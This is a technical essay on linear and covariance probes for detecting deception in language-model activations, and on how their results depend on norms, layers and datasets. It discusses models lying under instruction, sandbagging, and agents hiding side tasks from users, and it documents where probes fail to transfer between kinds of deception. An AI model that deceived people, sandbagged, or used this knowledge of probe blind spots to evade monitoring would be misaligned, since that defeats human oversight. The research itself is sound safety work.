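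A single high-variance coordinate can dominate a variance ratio. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 300 and the other 8,191 each have a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate then supplies 92% of the total variance. If deception doubled the standard deviation of every other coordinate and left this one unchanged, the ratio of deceptive to honest total variance would be only 1.25, even though the ratio for each of the other coordinates would be 4. The sampling error would also be almost as large as for a single axis, because one coordinate supplies nearly all the variance.

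The same problem affects variance shares. On one deception dataset in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), the first principal component's share of the variance rose from 16.2% in a 4-billion-parameter model to 90.2% in a 27-billion-parameter model. A few large coordinates might account for this increase, so it doesn't by itself show a change in how the model represents deception.

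Large values don't always inflate the variance, however. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a handful of coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size at a single token position, and these values hardly change from one input to the next. Such a coordinate adds a lot to the norm but almost nothing to the variance if a researcher samples only that position. Pooling tokens from many positions can make the same coordinate dominate the variance. Suppose a coordinate equals 1,000 at one token in every 100 and zero at all others. Its variance is 9,900, more than that of the other 8,191 coordinates combined if each has a variance of 1.

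Now suppose that 1.5% of the tokens in deceptive answers have this large value, perhaps because those answers contain more line breaks, while the share in honest answers stays at 1%. The class variance ratio becomes 1.27 without any change in how the model represents honesty.

Leaving out the extreme tokens would fix this example, but it might not be enough in general. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, which are single huge values at very few tokens, from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at most tokens. The study found 10 outlier features in LLaMA-2 7B and 25 in LLaMA-2 13B, none of them in the coordinates with massive activations. A more general remedy is to scale each coordinate to variance one over the pooled data, as the usual probe training already does, before adding up the class variances. The median of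 the ratios for individual coordinates is also worth reporting, because a few extreme ratios have little effect on it.

### How studies of truth probes use these ratios

Researchers have mostly used the between-to-within ratio to choose a layer for probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. A false statement need not be deceptive, but the method also applies to deception probes. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) computed the ratio at each layer of LLaMA3-8B from activations at the last token of each statement. They chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there across several datasets.

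Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, used the same technique, which they credit to Bürger and colleagues and to a 2024 Anthropic study of probes for models with hidden triggers. For Llama-3.1-8B they also arrived at layer 12. For the older Llama-2-7B, the ratio peaked only for statements about Spanish translations, with minimal separation on the other topics. This was a useful warning of how probes would perform on that model. When trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones, the probes for Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics, while those for Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four. The paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar.

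Poulis and colleagues questioned the practice of choosing a single layer. They built nine tasks, each with 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true and half false. Some statements require one fact, such as "The city of Paris is in France", while others require counting the cities in a list that belong to a country or doing arithmetic with up to three operations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks. Probes reached AUROCs close to 1 from early or middle layers on simple facts, but on arithmetic and most of the counting tasks they began to work only in much later layers, and some never reached an AUROC close to 1.

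Their results also show that good separation can be misleading. A probe trained on simple city statements separated true from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But on negated versions of the same statements, its AUROC was close to zero in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The direction that separated the classes in training depended on whether the sentence contained "not".

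To trace this across layers, they used variance shares. Bürger and colleagues had described one truth direction that works for affirmative and negated statements alike and another that reverses when the statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along each:

| Layer | Direction that reverses | General truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
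| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | smaller, and falling | larger |

The two shares are about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen for its high ratio. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture from that layer reflects a transition in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Here the variance shares provide information that the between-to-within ratio can't, because the researchers compared directions whose meaning they had already established by testing them on both kinds of sentence.

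"Truth-related variance" is an unusual denominator, though. Bürger and colleagues subtracted each topic's average activation, then averaged the true and the false statements separately within each topic, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth. The first two principal components of what remained closely matched the two truth directions and accounted for over 60% of its variance, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. Comparing shares between papers therefore requires checking which kind of variance each paper divides by.

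At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction's raw share of the total variance ranged from 0.49% for sums with three operations to 29.30% for statements joining two facts. In seven of the nine tasks, some direction perpendicular to the truth direction had a larger share. Probes sometimes did well even when the share was small. On the task of checking two cities against a country, the share was only 3.28%, yet the probe's AUROC was close to 1. The probe also did well on sums with one operation, where the share was 1.01%, but reached an AUROC of only about 0.8 on the hardest version of counting within a single country, where the share was 1.12%.

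### What variance ratios are good for

The between-to-within ratio is useful for choosing layers. It requires only the class means and variances, so a researcher can scan all 80 layers of a large model without training a probe at each one. Because of the trouble with negated statements, it makes sense to compute the ratio on several kinds of example and prefer layers where it is high for all of them. The choice of layer doesn't always matter much. For the deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues tested, it mattered so little compared with the wording of the instructions that they used layer 20 for their later experiments.

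The class variance ratio can rule out a large uniform rescaling. If deception multiplied every activation by c, the ratio would be c² along every axis. If norms vary by 5% within each class, a rescaling of about 13% could explain an AUROC of 0.96 and would produce a ratio of 1.28. A rescaling of about 25% could explain an AUROC of 0.999 and would produce a ratio of 1.56. With 100 examples per class, a measured ratio of 1.00 along one axis would exclude the 25% rescaling but not the 13% one. With 1,000 examples per class, it would exclude any rescaling above about 6%.

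Checking several axes makes the test stricter, because a uniform rescaling would produce the same ratio on each. Ratios of 1.6 on one axis and 0.9 on another would be evidence against it if the difference exceeds the sampling error. But variance ratios can't rule out a shift that adds length along the honest mean, as in the variant of case A, because such a shift leaves every variance unchanged. Detecting it requires measuring the norms.

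## How can an experiment separate direction from magnitude, and what have such experiments found?

The most direct experiment is to train one probe on the norms of the activations and another on their directions, then compare both with an ordinary probe. Aparin and Gaintseva did this for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, and found that probes without access to the norm did as well as ordinary ones. A limited search found no such experiment on honest and deceptive activations, so the evidence about deception is indirect.

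### The three-probe test

The test needs labelled activations from one layer of a model.

1. Split the examples into a training set and a held-out set. If honest and deceptive answers come in pairs, keep both halves of a pair in the same set.
2. Train an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations, h.
3. Divide each activation by its own norm and train a second linear probe on the results, h/|h|.
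4. Train a third probe on the norms alone, so that its only input is the single number |h|.
5. Compare how well the three probes do on the held-out examples.

If the classes differ in direction, the unit-normalised probe should match the raw one, and the norm-only probe should do little better than guessing. If they differ only in length, the norm-only probe should do well and the unit-normalised probe should fail.

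Deception probes usually standardise each coordinate, but for a direction-only probe this has to come after the division by the norm. Standardising first moves the origin to the average of the data, so the division would remove distance from that average instead of the norm. A norm-only probe with one weight and a constant can only learn that longer activations are more deceptive, or that shorter ones are. If deceptive activations were often unusually long and equally often unusually short, the probe would miss this pattern unless |h|² were added as a second input.

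Chance can also move an uninformative norm's AUROC away from 0.5. With 100 held-out examples per class, the AUROC falls between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of experiments. With 1,000 per class, the range narrows to 0.47–0.53.

The earlier worked example shows which results are possible. Let honest activations have 8,192 coordinates, a mean of length 100 and a standard deviation of 1 on each coordinate. With enough training data to find the best linear probe, the AUROCs are:

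| What deception does | Raw | Unit-normalised | Norm-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies every activation by 1.05 (case A) | 0.9997 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Adds 5 along the honest mean (variant of A) | 0.9998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Adds 5 at a right angle to the honest mean (case B) | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.53 |
| Doubles the scatter around the mean (case C) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Cases A and B give the two clear results. In the variant of A, all three probes do well because the shift changes both length and angle.

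In case C, the raw probe fails but the other two succeed. Doubling the scatter lengthens a typical activation from 135 to 207 while the mean stays at 100, so the mean makes up a smaller part of each activation. The cosine between a typical activation and the mean falls from 0.74 to 0.48, and a linear probe can detect this difference once all activations are scaled to the same length. Dividing by the norm can therefore make information available to a linear probe as well as remove it.

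### Three further checks

When the three-probe test gives a mixed result, some further checks can help. They all use stored activations, so they don't require running the model again.

An experimenter can **match the classes on norm** by pairing each deceptive activation with an honest one whose norm is within, say, 1% of it, and discarding everything without a partner. The two classes then have practically the same norms, so a probe trained on the matched examples must be using direction if it still separates them. An advantage of this check is that it doesn't alter the activations. It doesn't work when the norms hardly overlap. In case A, the norms are about 135 and 142 with a spread of about 1, so almost no activation would have a partner, but the norms alone would already separate the classes.

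One experiment **exchanges norms**: it gives each deceptive activation the norm of an honest one and vice versa, leaves all directions unchanged, and rescores the activations with the raw probe's weights fixed. In case B, the AUROC stays at 0.9998. In case A, it drops to nearly zero because the honest activations are now longer, so the probe ranks them as more deceptive. In the variant of A, it drops to about 0.31, which means the probe was relying on both direction and length, and slightly more on length.

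Retraining probes, as in the three-probe test, shows what information is available in the activations, whereas exchanging norms shows what one particular probe relies on. The exchange suits the usual training pairs because both copies contain the same words. A researcher can therefore exchange norms token by token, so differences between, say, a period and a noun won't affect the result.

**Removing the shared mean direction and retraining.** The experimenter computes the unit vector u along the average honest activation in the training set, replaces every activation h with h − (h·u)u, and trains a new probe. As explained earlier, a linear probe can detect a pure change of length only through a nonzero mean, so the AUROC falls to 0.5 in case A and its variant but doesn't change in case B.

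A smaller drop is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, where two coordinates share a random disturbance, removing the mean direction would lower the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.76, but only because the probe could no longer cancel the disturbance.

### Results for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity

Aparin and Gaintseva ran the three-probe test on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used four datasets. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, CivilComments contains toxic and non-toxic online comments, and SST-2 and IMDB contain positive and negative film reviews. They report accuracy, for which guessing gives about 50%. These are the averages over the seven models:

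| Dataset | Raw | Unit-normalised | Norm-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CivilComments | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| IMDB | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

Dividing the activations by their norm changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points across the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes that used only the norm had accuracies between 45.2% and 57.9%.

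The last column shows how much the norm varies in each model on TruthfulQA, the dataset closest to deception. It gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average norm, measured at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers.

| Model | Raw | Unit-normalised | Norm-only | Variation in norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86.0% | 85.5% | 50.5% | 8.9% |
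| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 51.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.6% | 74.0% | 56.2% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.2% | 66.5% | 56.1% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.7% | 51.5% |

The evidence is strongest for the large Llama models, where the raw probe does well and the norm-only probe does not. For Gemma, the raw probe barely beats guessing, so normalisation could not have lowered its accuracy much. Gemma's results on IMDB film reviews are more informative. The raw probe was 75.4% accurate there and the norm-only probe 51.1%. Gemma's norms vary far more than those of the other models, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the norm-only probe's failure.

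The norm may carry some information about truthfulness. All seven norm-only accuracies on TruthfulQA are above 50%, and their average is the highest of the four datasets. For Qwen2.5-7B, the norm-only accuracy is 7.9 points above guessing, compared with 20.1 for the raw probe. All seven results could be above 50% by chance, since the models saw the same questions and a quirk of those questions would affect them all. Even if the effect is real, it is much too small to explain the raw probes' accuracies.

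More importantly, the study tested truthfulness, which is different from deception. A model that repeats a popular misconception may be making an honest mistake, whereas in the usual deception data the researcher instructs the model to deceive. That instruction could change the norm even if the difference between a true and a false answer doesn't. The study is good evidence that several high-level concepts show up in direction and hardly at all in norm. This makes the same result more likely for deception, but the test still has to be run on deceptive activations.

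### How much norms vary by token

The same study measured norms on ten collections of text, from news articles to computer code. How much the norms varied depended mostly on which tokens were included. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average norm, again three quarters of the way through the layers.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
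|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

The huge values in the middle column come mainly from including the first token of each prompt, which outweighs the variation among the other tokens. Gemma's norms vary a lot even at a fixed position, and Aparin and Gaintseva suspect this is because Gemma also normalises the output of its blocks.

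The last column matters most for deception probes, because they mostly read the tokens of an answer. The earlier estimate, that a 13% difference in norm could explain an AUROC of 0.96, assumed a spread of 5%. The spread measured for Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier version of the model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues probed, is 15.7%. With that spread, the difference would have to be about 50% for a single token. Averaging over an answer would reduce the required difference, because some of the spread is between tokens of the same answer. Even so, honest and deceptive answers would have to differ greatly in norm for magnitude alone to explain the published results.

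### What matching scores can't show

When the unit-normalised probe does as well as the raw one, the norm is unnecessary, but it could still be informative. In the variant of case A, every probe has an AUROC of at least 0.997, so comparing only the raw and unit-normalised probes would not reveal that the norm also separates the classes. The norm-only probe is needed to show this. Even with all three results, we can't tell which cue the raw probe relies on when both are available, so we also need to exchange the norms.

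Normalising can also leave evidence of a change in magnitude. Suppose that one coordinate always equals 50, and the others together have length 50 in honest activations and 60 in deceptive ones, with no change in their relative sizes. The norm is then 70.7 for honest activations and 78.1 for deceptive ones, so dividing by it changes the fixed coordinate to 0.71 and 0.64 respectively. A probe on the normalised activations can use this coordinate to separate the classes, even though the original activations differed only in the length of the other coordinates.

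The probe isn't making a mistake, because the activation as a whole has changed direction. But it would be wrong to conclude that deception has its own direction in activation space, because the fixed coordinate has nothing to do with deception. The example is plausible, since some models have a few very large coordinates that hardly change between inputs.

Two controls can detect whether a probe on normalized activations still relies on magnitude because of a fixed coordinate. The first removes that coordinate before dividing by the norm. The remaining coordinates then become identical in both classes, and the probe fails. The second matches the classes on norm. Two activations with the same norm and the same fixed coordinate must also have the same length in the other coordinates, so the probe cannot separate the classes.

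Aparin and Gaintseva ran none of the three further checks. Their norm-only results make it unlikely that overall length plays a large role for the concepts they tested, but don't show whether the unit-normalised probes benefited from changes in the relative size of different parts of the activation.

### The norm still affects how well the model works

In the second half of their study, on steering, they computed a direction for each concept from the mean difference between positive and negative examples, then rotated every activation until its cosine with this direction reached a chosen value. Separately, they multiplied each activation's norm by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2, which changes the norm without changing the angle.

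They tracked a task score, such as the share of film reviews that turn out positive, and perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity ratio of 2 means perplexity is twice as high as without steering.

| Cosine with steering direction | Perplexity ratio, same norm | Perplexity ratio, norm +20% | Change in task score, same norm | Change in task score, norm +20% |
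|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 points | +0.84 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 points | +6.02 points |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 points | +7.33 points |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 points | +4.83 points |

At the strongest angle, raising the norm by 20% cut perplexity about 1.8-fold and changed the task score by less than 1.5 points. This fits the probe results, since the angle determines how much of the concept the model expresses, and the norm mainly affects whether the text stays coherent. The practical benefit is smaller than the 1.8-fold drop suggests, because a model with 84 times its normal perplexity is still badly damaged. At a cosine of 0.3, which gives nearly the full gain in task score, the extra norm makes practically no difference.

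Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that once the steered concept takes up a large part of an activation, a larger norm lets the activation carry more information about other things. Another possible explanation is that raising the norm mostly protects the steered activation from what later layers add to it. In Llama and Qwen models, the next block receives the same normalised input whatever the norm is. But the block adds its output to the residual stream, where it changes the direction less if the stream's norm is larger. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

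A quantity can affect a model's behaviour without encoding the concept a probe is meant to detect. For example, if changing activation norms altered a model's behaviour, that wouldn't show that the norms encode deception.

### How activations shift under deceptive instructions

The closest evidence on instructed deception comes from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Models judged factual statements as "True" or "False" after being told to be honest, told to be deceptive, or given neither instruction. They often followed the instruction to deceive. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 97% under the truthful instruction to 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 98% to 16%.

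For these two models, the researchers took the activation at the last token before the answer and passed it through a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, with 16,384 features per layer for Gemma and about 128,000 for Llama. They averaged the feature values over all statements for each instruction, and compared the averages in three ways:

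- The Euclidean distance between the two average feature vectors, which grows if they differ in direction or in length.
- Their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them.
- The feature overlap, which is the number of features active under both instructions divided by the number active under at least one.

Truthful and neutral instructions gave nearly the same result, with a cosine above 0.95 and an overlap above 0.80 at every layer. Deceptive instructions produced a much larger shift. In Llama, the cosine and the overlap with the truthful average fell sharply between layers 10 and 16, and the distance rose to a peak. In Gemma, the largest shift came around layer 21. Long and colleagues plot the truthful–deceptive values without stating the numbers.

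The drop in cosine is the most useful result here because it shows that the two averages point in different directions. If deception had only multiplied the average feature vector by a constant, the distance would have grown, but the cosine would have stayed at 1 and the same features would have been active. The distance adds little because a reader can't tell how much of it comes from length. For example, two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.8 are 6.3 apart, but if one of them has length 15, they are 9.2 apart. Reporting the lengths of the averages would have solved this.

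The study also measures directions in the space of features, not activations. Gemma's autoencoder sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, so lengthening an activation without turning it could push more features over their thresholds and lower both the overlap and the cosine. Two features can also represent nearly the same direction in activation space, and switching from one to the other would change the features a lot but the activation very little. The study is therefore moderate evidence for a difference in direction, and it doesn't establish whether the norms differ as well.

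The linear probes in the study predict whether the model will answer "True" or "False" under a given instruction, not whether it is being honest, so the study also isn't a version of the three-probe test.

### Does a probe that reads covariance do better?

A linear probe on one activation can't detect how activations vary across an answer. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared linear probes with a probe that can. They trained both on 163,016 transcripts in which they labelled knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false.

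Their linear detector consists of logistic regressions on six layers, each of which reads a single token near the end of the transcript. They divide all activations from a layer by the same constant, so differences in norm between examples remain. The covariance probe works differently:

1. It scales every token's activation at each of the six layers to the same length.
2. It joins the six activations for each token and compresses them to 64 numbers.
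3. It computes the average of these numbers over the tokens of the final exchange, and their covariance, which records how they vary together from token to token.
4. It feeds the average and 256 features derived from the covariance into a linear classifier.

This covariance describes variation among the tokens of one transcript, whereas the class variance ratio describes variation among examples.

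The main test used SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent carries out an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers asked the agent a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

Neither probe was better on every model. With Kimi K3 as the agent, the covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.98 and the linear probe 0.89. At a 1% false alarm rate, the covariance probe detected 64.5% of the steps after the side task began, and the linear probe detected 16.4%. With Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe detected more, 45.6% compared with 29.1%. Of the four types of probe in the study, the covariance probe had the highest detection rate on five of the nine models and the linear probe on one. On the larger models other than Kimi K3, the AUROCs of all four types were within 0.05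 of each other.

Even where the covariance probe does better, covariance may not be the reason. The probe also uses many tokens instead of one, combines layers, and on Kimi K3 has about 5.5 million trainable parameters compared with 43,000. A small transformer probe in the study also uses many tokens and all six layers but doesn't compute a covariance. It did nearly as well on Kimi K3, with an AUROC of 0.98 and a detection rate of 61.2%, which suggests that most of the gain on that model came from using more of the transcript.

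The first step of the covariance probe is more relevant to magnitude. It scales all activations to the same length, so the probe has no direct access to the norm, yet it still detects hidden side tasks very well. So a good detector of knowing falsehoods doesn't need the norm. But Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't report a version of the probe that keeps the norm, so we don't know whether norms would have helped. The example with the fixed coordinate also applies here.

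### The missing baseline for deception

A norm-only probe trained on honest and deceptive activations is still lacking. Studies of deception probes control for other explanations. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* compares its probes with a classifier that sees only the words of the answer, and tests whether the probes merely track the model's uncertainty about the next token. Zolfaghari shuffles the labels, matches answers on length, adds noise to both classes and keeps examples with the same question together.

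A norm-only probe would be especially useful for Zolfaghari's data. The honest and dishonest activations come from two separately fine-tuned copies of each model, one trained on correct answers and the other on incorrect ones. If fine-tuning gave one copy's activations slightly larger norms overall, a linear probe could tell the copies apart by norm alone. The study also averages activations over all tokens of a text. An opening token with a very large norm would contribute less to this average in longer texts, so the norm of the averaged activation would partly reflect text length. The study's matching on length helps control for this.

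A good first experiment on instructed deception would be to test a norm-only probe on both the usual training pairs and a test set with freely worded answers. If the probe succeeds on the training pairs, that would suggest the instruction causes the difference in norm. If it succeeds only on the freely worded answers, wording or formatting would be the more likely cause.

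## Does deception lie along one direction or several?

Deception probably lies along several directions that partly overlap. A probe trained on one kind of deception often fails on another, and sometimes scores honest examples as more deceptive than deceptive ones. But a probe trained on many kinds tends to do better, so the kinds seem to have something in common.

Even if honest and deceptive activations differ in direction, deception could lie along several directions rather than one. Role-play, instructed lies and pretended ignorance could each change the activations' direction in a different way.

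### What one direction or several would look like

Each kind of deception has its own mean difference between deceptive and honest activations. If all deception lies along a single line, these mean differences point the same way. If it occupies a subspace, they point different ways but fit into a few dimensions. If each kind has its own direction, every new kind adds a dimension. Distinguishing a shared subspace from separate directions requires many kinds of deception, because three mean differences never span more than three dimensions.

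One dataset with honest and deceptive labels can't show whether deception lies along one direction or several. It has only one difference between class means, and removing that direction from the activations makes the means equal. By the LEACE theorem discussed earlier, no linear predictor then has a lower loss than a constant guess. So researchers have to compare datasets, usually by training a probe on one and testing it on another.

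The next table shows what to expect from such a test if there are two kinds of deception, each with a mean difference of length 5, and activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| Cosine between the mean differences | Probe for one kind, tested on the other | Probe halfway between, tested on either |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.994 |
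| −0.3 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.0002 | no such probe |

A probe trained on one kind of deception can transfer well to another without the two sharing a direction, since the AUROC is still 0.96 when their directions are 60 degrees apart. A single probe can also detect both kinds when transfer between them is poor. At a cosine of −0.3, a probe for one kind tends to score deceptive activations of the other kind below honest ones, but a probe pointing halfway between the two directions detects both.

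### Two directions for truth

The idea that several directions are involved goes back to work on true and false statements. Bürger and colleagues wanted to know why probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. They modelled each activation as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G works the same way for both kinds of sentence, while t_P reverses when the sentence contains "not".

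Under this model, true and false affirmative statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), and negated ones by 2(t_G − t_P). A probe trained only on affirmative statements will point roughly along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is then proportional to

(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two directions have equal lengths, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false statements above true ones. Bürger and colleagues measured AUROCs along t_P alone that were close to one for affirmative statements and close to zero for negated ones.

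The general direction alone separated both kinds of statement with an AUROC of 0.98. So one direction is enough to classify the statements if the training data include both kinds, even though describing the data takes two dimensions. Adding German translations or statements containing "and" or "or" revealed no important third dimension.

The classifier built on this direction also worked on lies that LLaMA3-8B generated in role-play, such as an estate agent's lie to hide a termite problem. It correctly classified 94% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues still claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. After they removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, although it failed on other topics.

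### Kumar's test on Gemma 3

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar applied the question to deception, using four Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each of the three datasets has 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples:

- D-RepE consists of factual questions, with a system prompt that asks for either an honest or a deliberately false answer.
- D-Role consists of conversations in which the model plays a character who deceives.
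- D-MASK comes from a benchmark called MASK and contains answers that contradict what the model appears to believe.

Kumar also planned a dataset on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, but no model produced more than one usable example.

The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the response. On held-out D-RepE examples, they had AUROCs of at least 0.998 in all four models. A classifier given only the words of the response scored about 0.48 to 0.56.

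Kumar then trained probes on only the first k principal components of the activations:

| Components used | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| All coordinates | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The first row isn't strong evidence against a single direction, though Kumar treats it as such. The probe in the last row has one weight vector, so it also uses a single direction, and it is nearly perfect. A probe on 50 components likewise combines them into one weighted sum. The number of components therefore measures how many high-variance axes it takes to build the probe direction, not how many directions deception has.

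For example, suppose activations vary with topic along one axis, with a standard deviation of 10, and deception shifts them by 5 along another axis, where the standard deviation is 1. The first principal component is the topic axis, so a probe that uses only this component has an AUROC of 0.5. Adding the second component raises the AUROC to 0.9998, even though deception lies along a single direction.

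### A test that could hardly succeed

Kumar also ran a principal component analysis on the differences between the deceptive and honest activations in each pair, Δᵢ, and repeated it on 1,000 randomised versions of the data, each made by reversing the signs of randomly chosen differences. A component counted as significant if its variance exceeded that of the corresponding component in 95% of the randomised versions. No component met this threshold, and Kumar concludes that deception consists of many weak features and doesn't form a coherent subspace.

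The algebra suggests that this test could hardly have found anything. (This is an analysis of the procedure, not a published finding.) Without centring, the components come from the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ

Reversing the signs of the Δᵢ does not change M, because (−Δᵢ)(−Δᵢ)ᵀ = ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ. The real and randomised data therefore have identical components, so no component of the real data can stand out from the randomised ones.

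Standard software usually subtracts the average difference first, which makes the problem worse. If deception shifts all activations the same way, this centring removes the shift from the real data but not from the randomised data, where the average is already close to zero. For example, if the differences average 5 along one axis with a standard deviation of 1, the variance along that axis after centring is 1 in the real data and about 26 in the randomised data, so the test would miss a clear direction.

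The published figures fit this explanation. Kumar gives the ratio of the first component's variance to the randomised threshold for eight combinations of model and data, and the ratios run from 0.798 to 1.000. A better test would compare the length of the average difference before and after random sign changes. With 800 pairs in the example above, this length would fall from 5 to about 0.2.

### Do probes transfer between kinds of deception?

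The transfer results are much better evidence. Kumar tested each probe on the two datasets it hadn't been trained on:

| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RepE → D-Role | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| D-RepE → D-MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| D-Role → D-RepE | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| D-Role → D-MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| D-MASK → D-RepE | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
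| D-MASK → D-Role | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

The same probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on their own datasets. None of the 24 transfer results reached 0.90, the level Kumar set in advance for a single direction, and 11 were below 0.5.

One possible explanation is that the probes were trained on different layers, since Kumar chose the best layer for each training dataset. To check this for the two larger models, Kumar retrained each probe at the best layer for the test dataset. Average transfer fell slightly, from 0.711 to 0.663 for the 12B model and from 0.602 to 0.574 for the 27B model. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the starting values are meant to replicate the transfer table, but the table's entries average only 0.58 and 0.42 for these models.

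A probe might also fail on another dataset because training produced a poor weight vector, even if a shared direction existed. This explanation is harder to dismiss. Each probe had about 1,200 training examples, while three of the four models have between 2,560 and 5,376 coordinates per activation. Many different weight vectors therefore separate the training data perfectly, and the training method determines which one the probe uses.

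Probes have also failed to transfer in Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. They trained a probe at layer 40 in the same way as the benchmark's own layer 20 probe, on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, and compared the two.

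| Test set | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Wrong choices under harm pressure | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denied knowledge under harm pressure | 0.12 | 0.94 |

In the last test set, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. The probe at layer 20 ranks these lies backwards. The probe at layer 40 ranks them correctly, but it ranks the insider trading cases backwards. So the choice of layer matters here, unlike in Kumar's check, and neither layer works for every kind of lie.

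An independent test in 2026 found a similar problem in five smaller Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the researcher trained separate probes on Apollo Research's role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging responses. On held-out examples from the dataset a probe was trained on, the average AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests on the other datasets, the average was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 across the five models.

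The 70B model wrote all the responses, so the smaller models were processing another model's lies. The datasets also differ in format, since role-play is free conversation and sandbagging is multiple choice. The results are therefore weak evidence about Apollo Research's original probe, but they show how easily a probe can learn something specific to its dataset.

### What does a score below chance mean?

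A probe with an AUROC of 0.157 gives the honest example a higher deception score than the deceptive one in about 84% of random pairs. It still separates the classes, but in reverse order. Flipping the sign of the weights would raise the AUROC to 0.843, though knowing when to flip it would require labelled examples of the new kind of deception.

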